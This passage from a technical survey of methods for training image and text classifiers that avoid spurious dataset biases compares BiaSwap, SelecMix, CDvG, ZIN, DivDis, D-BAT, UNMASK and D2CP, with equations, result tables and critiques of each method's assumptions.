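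2. Train a swapping autoencoder, a network that splits an image into content and style and can join the content of one image to the style of another. A second network checks the result by comparing small patches of it with patches of the image that supplied the style. BiaSwap takes these patches mainly from the regions on which the biased classifier relies, so that the bias makes up most of the style it transfers.
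3. Join the content of aligned images to the style of bias-free ones, keep the label, and train an ordinary classifier on the old and new images together.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, BiaSwap turns an image of a young woman into one of a young man and keeps the sunglasses and smile. The aligned images keep their normal weight in training, so the classifier stays accurate on them. When 0.5% of the Colored MNIST training images were bias-free, BiaSwap scored 98.49% on aligned test images, while Learning from Failure scored 72.85%. BiaSwap's unbiased accuracy was 85.76%, which implies about 84% on the bias-free test images, so the usual colour still helps it somewhat.

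Transferring bias matters more than varying the images. At a share of 1%, BiaSwap raised unbiased accuracy from 48.76% to 83.74%, whereas repainting the digits in the style of random paintings lowered it to 40.79%.

Most of BiaSwap's success depends on choosing the right images to swap between. On Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy was 86.03% with the full method, 84.16% when the patches came from random locations, and only 43.04% when the method did not first separate aligned from bias-free images. On BFFHQ, the corresponding figures on bias-free faces were 58.87%, 51.2% and 45.0%. Kim and colleagues explain that a swap between two aligned images produces another aligned image. This is true only if both images belong to the same class, which is how Jung and colleagues describe the pairing. A swap between an aligned yellow 3 and an aligned green 7 could produce a green 3, which is bias-free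 even though neither original image was.

Even when no image is bias-free, the first step marks some as bias-free, because some scores always lie above the average. In BAR, a dataset of actions in typical places, the average score was 0.0232, so an image counted as bias-free even if the classifier was right with 97% confidence. The marked images included climbers with mostly sky behind them and black-and-white photographs of divers. These images have a weaker form of the bias, and swapping it in raised accuracy from 49.59% to 52.44%. In Colored MNIST with no bias-free images, every 3 is yellow, so swapping within the class cannot supply another colour.

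### SelecMix: blending contradictory pairs

SelecMix uses a variant of mixup, a common augmentation that blends two images pixel by pixel, so it needs no generator. Hwang and colleagues call a pair contradictory if its images have the same label but different biases, or different labels but the same bias. Two aligned images can't form such a pair, so every contradictory pair contains at least one bias-free image.

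1. Train an auxiliary model that places images with similar biases close together.
2. For each image $x_i$ in a batch, choose a partner $x_k$. This is either the least similar image of the same class or the most similar image of another class, by the auxiliary model's measure.
3. Train the main model on the blend

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_k, \qquad \lambda \le \tfrac12, \qquad \tilde y = y_k.$$

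SelecMix may pair either a yellow 3 or a green 7 with a green 3. In both cases, the blend consists mostly of the green 3 and has the label 3. Unlike ordinary mixup, SelecMix does not blend the labels, because the colour that the green 7 shares with its partner would then still count as evidence for 7.

The auxiliary model uses a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. Let $p_{i,k}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $k$ relative to all other pairs that include $i$, and $P_i$ the other images of $i$'s class in the batch. The loss is

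$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{k \in P_i} \hat p_{i,k}^{\,q}\,\log p_{i,k},$$

where $\hat p_{i,k}$ has the same value as $p_{i,k}$ but training treats it as a constant. The factor works like the one in generalised cross entropy. Two yellow 3s that already lie close together attract each other strongly, while a green 3 far from them feels little pull and stays apart. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a share of 1%, SelecMix combined with Learning from Failure reached 43.68% with this auxiliary model and 43.35% with true bias labels, so finding the pairs was not the bottleneck.

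Hwang and colleagues point out that the method also gives existing bias-free samples more influence. If 0.5% of the images are bias-free, a batch of 256 contains 1.3 of them on average. If one of these is a green 3, it is the least similar partner for all of the roughly 25 other 3s in the batch, so it enters about 25 blends. By this rough estimate, about an eighth of all blends contain a bias-free image as the larger part.

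At 0%, no contradictory pair exists. The auxiliary model still returns the least similar 3, but that image may differ only in having thicker strokes, and the blend is another yellow 3. If the partner comes from another class, the blend has mostly that class's colour and that class's label, so predicting the label from colour still works.

When bias-free samples do exist, the comparison between SelecMix and DisEnt is less clear than the original results suggest. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested both, using the same classifier, augmentation and optimiser for every method.

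| Dataset and share | Tested by | Plain training | DisEnt | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Hwang and colleagues | 35.71% | 67.37% | 70.47% |
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Do and colleagues | 80.18% | 91.85% | 83.41% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | Hwang and colleagues | 26.10% | 33.80% | 41.87% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | Do and colleagues | 34.56% | 50.27% | 36.28% |

The order of the two methods reverses on both datasets. Do and colleagues used different data, with colour applied to the background instead of the digit and milder corruptions. They searched for the best learning rate for each method but mostly kept the other settings from the original papers, which may not suit SelecMix on the new data. Still, they had no stake in either method, and their figures are a reason not to treat SelecMix's lead as settled.

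Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic risk. If the bias is not easier to learn than the signal, the auxiliary model groups images by the signal, and the blended images can make the main model rely more on the bias. They add that nobody knows how to tell in advance whether a real dataset has this problem.

### CDvG: translating images into another class

Contrastive Debiasing via Generative Bias-transformation (CDvG), by Jung and colleagues, takes the replacement bias from other classes and needs no bias-free samples to recognise it. It relies on a weakness of image translation models, which redraw an image from one category to look like a member of another. In a known failure of one such model, CycleGAN, an apple translated into an orange keeps its shape and takes on only an orange's colour and texture.

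Jung and colleagues use StarGAN, a translation model that handles many categories at once. It consists of a generator $G$, which receives an image $x$ and a target class $y'$, and a discriminator, which judges whether images look real. The discriminator also contains a *domain classifier* $D_{\text{cls}}$, which names the class of an image and learns from the real training images by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}^{r}_{\text{cls}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log D_{\text{cls}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

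This is ordinary classification on biased data, so the domain classifier learns the bias just as a plainly trained classifier would. The generator then has to satisfy it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}^{f}_{\text{cls}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,y'}\big[-\log D_{\text{cls}}(y' \mid G(x,y'))\big].$$

If the domain classifier recognises 7s by their green colour, painting a 3 green is enough to make it answer 7.

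That explains why the colour changes. The shape probably stays because of StarGAN's reconstruction loss, which requires that translating an image back to its original class restores the original image. On fully aligned data, the class alone determines the original colour, so the generator can overwrite the colour and still recover it. It could not recover the particular handwriting of a 3 after turning it into a 7. Jung and colleagues gave this loss a very high weight on Colored MNIST.

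CDvG uses the generator as follows.

1. Train StarGAN on the biased training set, with the class labels as categories.
2. For each image $x$ with label $y$, draw a target class $y'$ at random and compute $x' = G(x,y')$. The translated image keeps the label $y$.
3. Crop and flip both versions at random, giving $\tilde x$ and $\tilde x'$. Contrastive methods usually distort colours as well, but Jung and colleagues left this out because so many biases involve colour.
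4. Train an encoder $E$ and a classifier $C$ on both versions, together with a contrastive loss.

The classification part of the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(C(E(\tilde x)),\,y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(C(E(\tilde x')),\,y\big).$$

For the contrastive part, a small additional network turns the encoder's output for each image into a vector. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ versions, and for two versions $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

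$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}_{i,k}/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the two versions are much more similar to each other than to everything else in the batch.

Suppose the versions are a yellow 3 and its green translation. To match them, the encoder has to use what they share, such as the digit and the handwriting. Colour would mislead it, because the batch also contains real green 7s. After training, CDvG discards the generator and classifies new images directly.

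Because $y'$ is random, it is sometimes the image's own class, and the translation then changes little. This happens for one in ten targets on Colored MNIST and half of them on BFFHQ.

### Evidence that the translator prefers the bias

Jung and colleagues first measured the accuracy of StarGAN's domain classifier during training on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on aligned images but stayed low on bias-free images, and how low depended on how malignant the bias was.

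They then tested the translated images with two further classifiers, which they trained on unbiased data. One, $C_B$, recognises the bias attribute, and the other, $C_S$, recognises the signal. The *bias loss* and *signal loss* compare each classifier's answer with the target class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(C_B(x'),\,y')\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(C_S(x'),\,y')\big].$$

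On Colored MNIST, the bias loss quickly fell to zero and the signal loss rose rapidly, so the translated images had the target's colour but not its digit. On BFFHQ, the generator also learned the bias better than the signal, but the gap between the two losses was smaller.

A high signal loss shows that the generator has not turned the 3 into a 7, but the result may not be a recognisable 3, since a green smudge would also have a high signal loss. Comparing $C_S$'s prediction with the original label would have tested this directly. The evidence that the content survives is instead the sample images and CDvG's accuracy of about 96% on Colored MNIST at 0%, which would hardly be possible if the translations had destroyed the digits. The samples from BAR have new backgrounds. Those from BFFHQ gain pink lips and eye makeup, or thick eyebrows and a beard, though they don't look much like real photographs.

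Removing parts of CDvG shows what each contributes on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

| Training | 0% bias-free | 1% bias-free | 5% bias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16.04% | 24.05% | 41.12% |
| CDvG without the generator | 18.29% | 21.37% | 31.13% |
| CDvG without the contrastive loss | 24.25% | 28.12% | 42.55% |
| Full CDvG | 28.44% | 33.25% | 42.75% |

At 0%, the translated images alone add about eight points to plain training, and the contrastive loss adds another four. Without the generator, the contrastive loss does little at 0% and lowers accuracy by ten points at 5%, because cropping and flipping leave the same corruption in both versions of an image. The full method still falls far short of the 80% that Nam and colleagues measured for a network trained on unbiased data.

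### Why CDvG can succeed when the data are ambiguous

With 0% bias-free samples, the training data fit a colour task as well as a shape task, so the data alone can't show which cue is the bias. CDvG therefore relies on the assumption that whatever the translator changes is bias. This is the usual assumption that the bias is the easier cue to learn, applied to a generator instead of a classifier's errors.

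The presumption can be false. Suppose the task on Colored MNIST at 0% is to name the colour instead of the digit. The labels 3 and 7 become "yellow" and "green", and the digit becomes the bias. The images and their division into classes are the same as before, so StarGAN would learn the same translations. It would paint a yellow 3 green, and CDvG would keep the label "yellow", which is now wrong. The contrastive loss would pull the yellow and green versions together, removing the colour information the task needs from the features.

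The trained network would be the same one that reaches 96% on digits. On a test set where colours and digits are unrelated, it would name the colour correctly only about one time in ten. A network trained the plain way would do very well, because it already relies on colour. This is an inference from how CDvG works, since Jung and colleagues report no experiment with the roles reversed. At 0%, an experiment is hardly necessary, because the two tasks give CDvG identical training data.

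BFFHQ may have a mild version of the problem. The smaller gap between the two losses suggests that the translator changes age along with gender. When it translates a young woman into the "old" class, it may add wrinkles as well as a beard, but CDvG still labels the result "young".

### Incomplete translation and weaker biases

The translator may also fail to fully translate a strong bias, which is the reason Jung and colleagues give for adding the contrastive loss. The loss can help when the bias consists of several visual cues and the translator changes only some of them, because the encoder then learns to ignore the changed cues. But it cannot teach the encoder to ignore a cue that stays the same in both versions. If every translated photograph kept a faint trace of its original corruption, the encoder could use that trace to match the versions and to predict the label.

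A better translator should reduce this problem. The newer StarGAN v2 does not use a domain classifier, so Jung and colleagues added one. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a share of 5%, using this translator raised CDvG's accuracy from 42.75% to 47.80%, but the network is six times as large. They also report that on a version of Biased MNIST with five biases, including background colour and texture, the translator found all of them according to their strength.

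Jung and colleagues state as CDvG's main limit that it suits highly biased data, and they leave datasets in which most samples are bias-free to future research. The limit seems to come from how CDvG translates images. If colour and digit were unrelated, only shape would distinguish a 3 from a 7, so the translator would have to change the shape, and CDvG would then train on images of 7s labelled 3. The ablation is consistent with this, since the generator's benefit shrinks from eight points with 0% bias-free samples to less than two with 5%. To use bias-free samples where they exist, Jung and colleagues combine CDvG with Learning from Failure, applying its weights to the classification loss of both the original and the translated image.

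### Large pretrained generators

StarGAN can only copy biases present in the training set. Text-to-image models are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so they can supply biases that the training set lacks, and most recent methods use these models.

The simplest case is a bias that the designers already know. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut out the object in each photograph and use a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it, from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They then train the encoder to give these versions matching representations, much as CDvG does, and finish with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, and 89.6% without the matching stage. The method assumes that the background is the bias and that everything needed to classify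 the object lies within its outline. It also uses group labels. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) also assumes that the groups are known, and generates the same number of images for each.

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, do without such knowledge by clustering the images first.

1. Describe each image by the features of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and cluster each class separately. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters itself.
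2. Invent a new word for each cluster and fine-tune the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion on prompts that combine the class name with the cluster's word.
3. Merge clusters whose words have become similar, and generate as many new images as the training set contains, favouring rare clusters. A merged group of 25 images gets ten times as many new images as one of 250.
4. Train a classifier on the real and generated images together.
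5. Generate a small extra set with equal numbers from every merged group, and retrain the classifier's last layer on it.

The last step follows Deep Feature Reweighting but uses generated images instead of validation images with bias labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift is a set of photographs of cats and dogs.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
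| With generated images from class names alone | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With generated images that favour rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real images only, last layer retrained on the best generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| All steps | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Generated images do not help by themselves, so the clusters matter. On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the gain comes from retraining the last layer. Results also depend on the size of the generated set. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy was 62.6% with 44 images and 73.4% with 132. Without bias labels, there is no direct way to find the best size.

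SAGE relies on the assumption that the bias shapes the clusters. Luo and colleagues checked this afterwards by measuring purity, the proportion of images whose bias attribute is the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 98.17% on CelebA, 93.66% on Waterbirds and 72.49% on MetaShift. If each class were left as a single cluster, it would be about 58%, 86% and 63%. The clusters therefore follow gender very closely in CelebA, but follow the furniture and bicycles in MetaShift only loosely. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting.

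MetaShift is the most interesting case because its training set contains no bias-free images. The cats appear with sofas and beds and the dogs with benches and bicycles, while the test images show both animals with shelves. SAGE combines each cluster's word only with the class the cluster came from, so it never prompts for a cat on a bench. Its 15-point improvement must come from something else, perhaps clusters in which the furniture is less prominent, or the variety that Stable Diffusion brings from its own training. Luo and colleagues describe SAGE as independent of external tools for finding the bias, but CLIP and Stable Diffusion supply a large amount of outside information.

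*BiasEdit* (May 2026) uses such information more directly, by naming the bias in words. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the method keeps the keywords that make the class more likely, drops the one that corresponds to the class label, and selects the keyword with the highest mutual information

$$I(Z;W) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid W),$$

where $Z$ records whether an image belongs to the class and $W$ whether it has the keyword. An image editor then follows written instructions. For the young faces in BFFHQ, the selected keyword was "woman", so one instruction turns a young woman into a young man and keeps the label. Another turns the young woman into an old woman and changes the label to "old".

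The method can therefore make bias-free samples even when the training set has none, and *BiasEdit* reports robust performance in that case. It assumes that words can describe the bias and that the strongest keyword left after removing the class name is not part of the signal. The second assumption could fail. With two equally common classes and perfect keywords, "woman" carries 1 bit of information about the class when the bias-free share is 0%, but only about 0.95 bits when it is 0.5%. If every old face and no young face had the keyword "wrinkles", that keyword would carry a full bit, and the method would choose it over "woman" at 0.5%. The editor would then smooth an old man's skin and leave the label "old". Real keywords are less regular, and on BFFHQ the method did identify gender as the bias.

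## Bringing in information from outside the training set

BiasEdit uses one pretrained model to identify the bias and another to edit it, so it can make bias-free images from a training set that has none. Other methods get outside information from unlabelled images or from a variable recorded with each sample, such as time or place. This information can replace an assumption about the training data, such as that the bias is easier to learn than the signal, but using it requires another assumption. For example, the dates of photographs can reveal a misleading background only if the link between background and label changed over time.

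### Recorded variables: ZIN

Lin and colleagues, who proved that pooled inputs and labels cannot identify the signal, propose adding a recorded variable $Z$. Their method, ZIN, uses $Z$ to divide the training data into environments and looks for features that predict the label the same way in each one.

Let $\Phi$ be the features, $\omega$ a classifier that uses them, and $\rho_k(Z)$ the degree to which a sample belongs to environment $k$. $R$ is the average loss, and $R_k$ is the same average with each sample's loss multiplied by $\rho_k(Z)$. The objective is

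$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

Each bracket measures the gap between the shared classifier and a classifier $\omega_k$ fitted to environment $k$ alone. The maximisation finds the division by $Z$ that makes these gaps largest, and the minimisation finds features that leave little or no gap under any division by $Z$.

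In the first process of the earlier two-feature example, only $X_2$'s agreement with the label differs between the two environments. If $Z$ reveals the environment, separate classifiers for each environment do no better than a shared one on $X_1$ alone, but their loss is about 0.012 bits lower when the model uses both features. Removing the bias feature $X_2$ closes this gap but raises the ordinary loss by 0.30 bits, so $\lambda$ has to be about 25 or more before ZIN drops it.

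Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the signal under some technical assumptions and two conditions, both of which are necessary:

- Once the signal is known, $Z$ carries no further information about the label. Otherwise, dividing the data by $Z$ creates a gap for the signal too, and ZIN penalises it.
- For every bias feature, some division by $Z$ changes how the feature predicts the label. Otherwise, ZIN has no reason to reject that feature.

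The proof covers choosing among given features and extends to linear combinations of them, but it does not cover features learned by a deep network. The second condition also rules out training sets with no bias-free samples, because colour then predicts every label in every possible environment and no choice of $Z$ can reveal it as a bias.

Lin and colleagues tested both conditions on simulated data spread over a square. The signal agreed with the label 80% of the time everywhere, while the bias agreed with it 99.9% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, so the bias's reliability changed along only one of the two coordinates. Plain training reached 16.60% accuracy in the worst test environment.

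| Variable used as $Z$ | Condition it violates | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate along which the bias changes | None | 77.21% |
| Both coordinates | None | 77.25% |
| The other coordinate | Second | 16.84% |
| The input itself | First | 25.99% |
| The input and the label | First | 58.85% |

ZIN did about as badly as plain training when given the wrong coordinate. The last row is relevant to EIIL, which weights each sample separately and so can divide the data by label. Lin and colleagues show that this freedom violates the first condition.

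On the smile-recognition task mentioned earlier, ZIN did no better than plain training in the worst test environment when $Z$ was a single facial annotation other than gender. Its accuracy there was 63.47% with four such annotations and 67.27% with seven. The latter is about eight points below IRM with environments based on gender. ZIN didn't need gender labels, but somebody still had to annotate every face and decide which annotations were suitable. High cheekbones, one of the seven, is a doubtful choice because smiling raises the cheeks.

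Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much environments differ before blaming the training method for a failure. Their diagnostic computes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, subtracts the lowest value from the highest, and reports the median difference over all features. If only a few of many features carry the bias, this median can stay near zero even when those features' correlations vary a great deal.

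### Unlabelled data in which the cues come apart

Suppose every labelled 3 is yellow and every labelled 7 is green, but some unlabelled images show green 3s. A colour rule and a shape rule agree on all the labelled images but disagree on the green 3s. Training two classifiers to fit the labels but disagree on the unlabelled images can therefore lead one to use colour and the other shape.

This approach suits training sets with no bias-free samples because it doesn't need labelled ones. When the bias correlates perfectly with the label, a rule based on the bias and a rule based on the intended feature both fit every training label, so the two classifiers can differ without either losing training accuracy.

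DivDis, introduced by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, works as follows:

1. Train one network with several output layers, or *heads*, usually two. Each head learns to predict the training labels.
2. On the unlabelled images, make the heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ as close to independent as possible, by minimising their mutual information

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\Vert\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

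3. Keep each head's overall mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, so that no head gives the same answer for every unlabelled image.
4. Choose one head.

If the two cues are unrelated in the unlabelled data, it is better to train the two heads to make independent predictions than to train them to always disagree, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to a colour-based head is still using colour.

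D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does aim for disagreement, and trains its models one after the other. The first model trains in the ordinary way. The second also fits the labels, but on each unlabelled image it incurs the penalty

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' class probabilities. If the first model is 99% sure that a green 3 is a 7, the penalty is about 3.9 when the second model agrees with equal confidence and 0.02 when it is equally sure of 3. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for two binary cues that both match the label perfectly, that if the first model uses one cue, the second learns the other. The proof requires unlabelled data that contain the cues in new combinations.

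D-BAT was tested on training sets with no bias-free samples. In two of these sets, each image combined a digit (0 or 1) with a picture of a garment or vehicle, and the digit was the bias.

| Task | Plain training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled images of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | |
| Coats and dresses | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
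| Cars and trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The unlabelled images don't have to show the same classes, but on the harder vehicle task most of the benefit disappeared when they didn't.

On a version of Waterbirds without bias-free training images, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 36.0% for two networks trained independently and chosen between by the same procedure. The conditions favoured DivDis, since the unlabelled images came from Waterbirds' artificially balanced validation set.

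DivDis did much worse on the ordinary version of CelebA, with 55.0% worst-group accuracy for hair colour compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. One likely reason is that a head that used only gender would make many errors on the training labels, because more than half of the people without blond hair are women.

### Choosing between the classifiers

The unlabelled images show that there are two rules, but not which one is intended. If the task were to name the colour, the same images would produce the same two heads, but the other head would be correct.

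Lee and colleagues offer three ways to choose a head. One is to find the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, have a person label them, and keep the head with more correct answers. They used 16 labels by default, and a single label was enough for the vehicle task. These are ordinary class labels, but they supply information that the training set lacks because they are for images on which the cues conflict. Another way is to have a person label a random selection of the unlabelled images. The person can do this in advance but has to label more images, because the selection will probably include some on which the heads agree.

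The third way to choose between heads is to look at Grad-CAM maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. On the vehicle images, the maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could choose the right head without any new labels. The maps would probably be less useful for telling a head that uses age from one that uses gender, since both show in the same parts of a face.

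### When the unlabelled data do not fit the method

If the unlabelled images have the same perfect correlation as the training set, the colour and shape rules agree on them too, so forcing the classifiers to differ cannot separate the cues. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) expect accuracy to approach chance level in this case. Unlabelled images from the same hospital or website as the training set could easily have this problem.

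The two methods also work best with different unlabelled data. On the vehicle task, D-BAT did best when the digit always pointed to the wrong vehicle in the unlabelled images, and DivDis did best when the digit pointed to the right vehicle in half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other proportions. D-BAT does worse when the digit is right half the time because it penalises agreement between the two rules, and the correct vehicle rule then agrees with the digit rule on half of the images. DivDis penalises dependence between the rules, so it does worse when the digit is always wrong and each rule's answer determines the other's.

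Adding more classifier heads did not help DivDis on the same fully correlated version of Waterbirds. With one pretrained network, its worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues had an oracle choose the best head, so poor selection cannot explain these results. The choice of network mattered more, with gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, changing only the unlabelled images reversed which of two networks did better. A simple feed-forward network scored 89.2% with one set and 55.4% with the other, while ResNet18 scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

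Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can learn that difference instead of a new cue. It could use colour on images that resemble the training set and give the opposite answer on photographs from another camera. It would then satisfy both parts of the objective without learning shape.

### Language models that propose text patterns

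Pretrained models can suggest what the bias is. UNMASK, the text method of Ravuru and Srivastava mentioned earlier, does this in a form that a program can check:

1. A language model reads batches taken from 5,000 training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a short executable test, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
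2. A second language model checks that the tests do what their descriptions claim. A program then keeps the patterns that are significantly associated with a class in one part of the data and again in another.
3. GPT-4o edits each remaining pattern out of example texts without changing their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated class falls significantly, UNMASK concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.
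4. The tests supply bias labels, which a standard debiasing method uses to form groups.

The third step depends on how well the language models can judge whether an edit has preserved the correct label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved it. These judgements add information about the signal beyond what the training labels provide.

On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the groups combine toxicity with mentions of eight identities. Retraining the last layer with UNMASK's groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.84%, from 58.97% with plain training. Earlier research reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Word statistics that passed the same significance tests gave 68.19%, so the language model's more complex patterns seem to have helped.

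For BERT trained on MNLI sentence pairs, the best correction was a variant of the product of experts. It raised accuracy by 12.58 points, to 64.99%, on HANS, a test set in which shared words between two sentences are misleading. Last-layer retraining did no better than plain training on MNLI, but it did better than this variant on CivilComments. UNMASK can therefore replace hand-made bias labels in training, but someone still has to choose the correction, which is hard without a trustworthy test set.

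### Diffusion models that separate image concepts

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents D2CP, a method for images that looks for a bias without naming it in words.

1. Train a diffusion model together with an encoder that describes each image by a set of separate concepts, from which the diffusion model has to reconstruct the image.
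2. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from the concepts.
3. Take the images that this classifier labels most confidently and find the concepts that contribute most to its decisions. Treat those that rank highly for both classes as the bias.
4. Turn their values into a guessed bias label for each image.
5. Train two branches of a frozen pretrained image model, one to predict the class and the other the guessed bias label. Remove from each branch's features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses, then apply group DRO.

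If the rows of $B^\top$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the bias classifier uses, the class branch replaces its features $h$ with

$$\tilde h = (I - BB^\top)\,h.$$

D2CP's diffusion model learns its concepts from the biased training images, so outside information enters only in the last step, through a pretrained image model. The third step relies on the familiar assumption that a classifier trained on biased data uses mainly the bias. If the signal is easier to learn, D2CP could select the signal instead. If no training samples are bias-free, one concept could also represent both the digit and its colour, since each determines the other.

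On CelebA, the guessed labels were correct for only 50.3% of the 1,387 blond men in the training set and wrong for 1.3% of the blond women. The group that D2CP treats as blond men would therefore contain about 700 men and 300 women. Men would still make up about 70% of that group, compared with about 6% of the blond class as a whole.

Zhao and colleagues also compared random, guessed and true bias labels, using the same two-branch training for each. In their version of CMNIST, the two classes are digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, and about 1% of the images are bias-free. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

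| Bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.34% | 68.51% | 0.0% |
| Guessed from concepts | 83.28% | 88.71% | 88.41% |
| True | 90.44% | 89.81% | 92.75% |

The concepts contain information about the bias, and on CelebA they are almost as useful as true labels. The full method reached 90.81% on Waterbirds, 91.80% on CelebA and 91.99% on CMNIST, but it also used groups inferred by XRM, an earlier method. On Waterbirds, XRM's groups gave 86.29% without the diffusion concepts, so much of the final result there does not depend on the concepts. Zhao and colleagues also chose which stage of training to report by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires true bias labels.

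### Biases that a pretrained model shares or misses

A more capable pretrained model is not necessarily less biased. After plain training, RoBERTa reached 74.48% accuracy on HANS, compared with about 52% for BERT. But its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 55.66%, about three points below BERT's. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining helped against misleading word overlap but did not remove the association between identity and toxicity. The experiment cannot show how much of that association came from pretraining and how much from the comments.

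A pretrained model can also fail to identify the bias. UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight identities in CivilComments but missed "male" and "female". Its executable tests cannot capture topic or style. On one part of RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between responses, none of its 95 candidate patterns passed the significance tests. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this could mean either that there were no surface cues or that the executable tests could not express them. For images, the UrbanCars experiment above showed how much accuracy a method can lose when a language model describes the bias poorly.

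A faint noise pattern left by one hospital's scanner would be even harder to handle. A vision-language model may have no word for it, and D2CP's encoder could leave it out because it matters little for reconstructing the image. ZIN would not require a name for the pattern, but it would need a suitable $Z$. The scanner's serial number would not work if the noise already identifies the scanner, because it would add no information. The date of the scan could work if the hospital used that scanner mainly for sick patients in some months and for everyone in others. But if the disease is more common in winter and the images don't determine every diagnosis, the date also helps predict the label, which violates ZIN's first condition.

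## The families compared as the bias-free share changes, and how their settings are chosen

Most of the results so far come from the people who proposed each method. Jung and colleagues ran several families on the same data, with bias-free shares down to 0%, and the table gives the unbiased accuracies. They copied the BiaSwap figures from the BiaSwap paper, which has none for 0%.

| Method | Colored MNIST, 0% | 0.5% | 5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
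|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 12.53 | 39.12 | 83.93 | 16.05 | 20.87 | 29.47 | 41.12 |
| ReBias (auxiliary model for a known bias) | 14.64 | 70.47 | 96.96 | 21.93 | 22.27 | 31.66 | 43.43 |
| Learning from Failure (errors of a biased model) | 13.16 | 66.54 | 83.30 | 15.88 | 25.58 | 37.96 | 48.49 |
| BPA (inferred groups) | 10.08 | 54.52 | 85.30 | 17.14 | 25.50 | 27.47 | 34.29 |
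| DisEnt (swapped features) | 11.65 | 62.13 | 85.00 | 18.76 | 28.62 | 36.51 | 46.41 |
| BiaSwap (swapped styles) | – | 85.76 | 90.85 | – | 29.11 | 35.25 | 41.62 |
| CDvG (image translation) | 96.16 | 95.73 | 96.73 | 28.44 | 31.50 | 35.16 | 42.75 |
| CDvG with Learning from Failure | 96.48 | 96.20 | 96.98 | 29.24 | 39.07 | 47.45 | 52.31 |

With no bias-free samples, CDvG beats plain training on coloured digits by more than 80 points, while the other single methods are all within three points of plain training. CDvG's accuracy barely changes as the share of bias-free samples rises, and by 5% ReBias is about as accurate.

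The gain is smaller on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where CDvG still leads at 0% but is only about 12 points above plain training. One likely reason is that a translator can easily replace a flat colour but cannot restore the object detail that pixelation or frost removes.

The BFFHQ results at 0% are harder to interpret. CDvG reached 48.80% and BPA 48.20%, compared with 37.93% for plain training. The gains show that the networks follow gender less, but a network that had learned little about either gender or age would also score close to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy on aligned faces would help show whether this happened, but Jung and colleagues do not report it.

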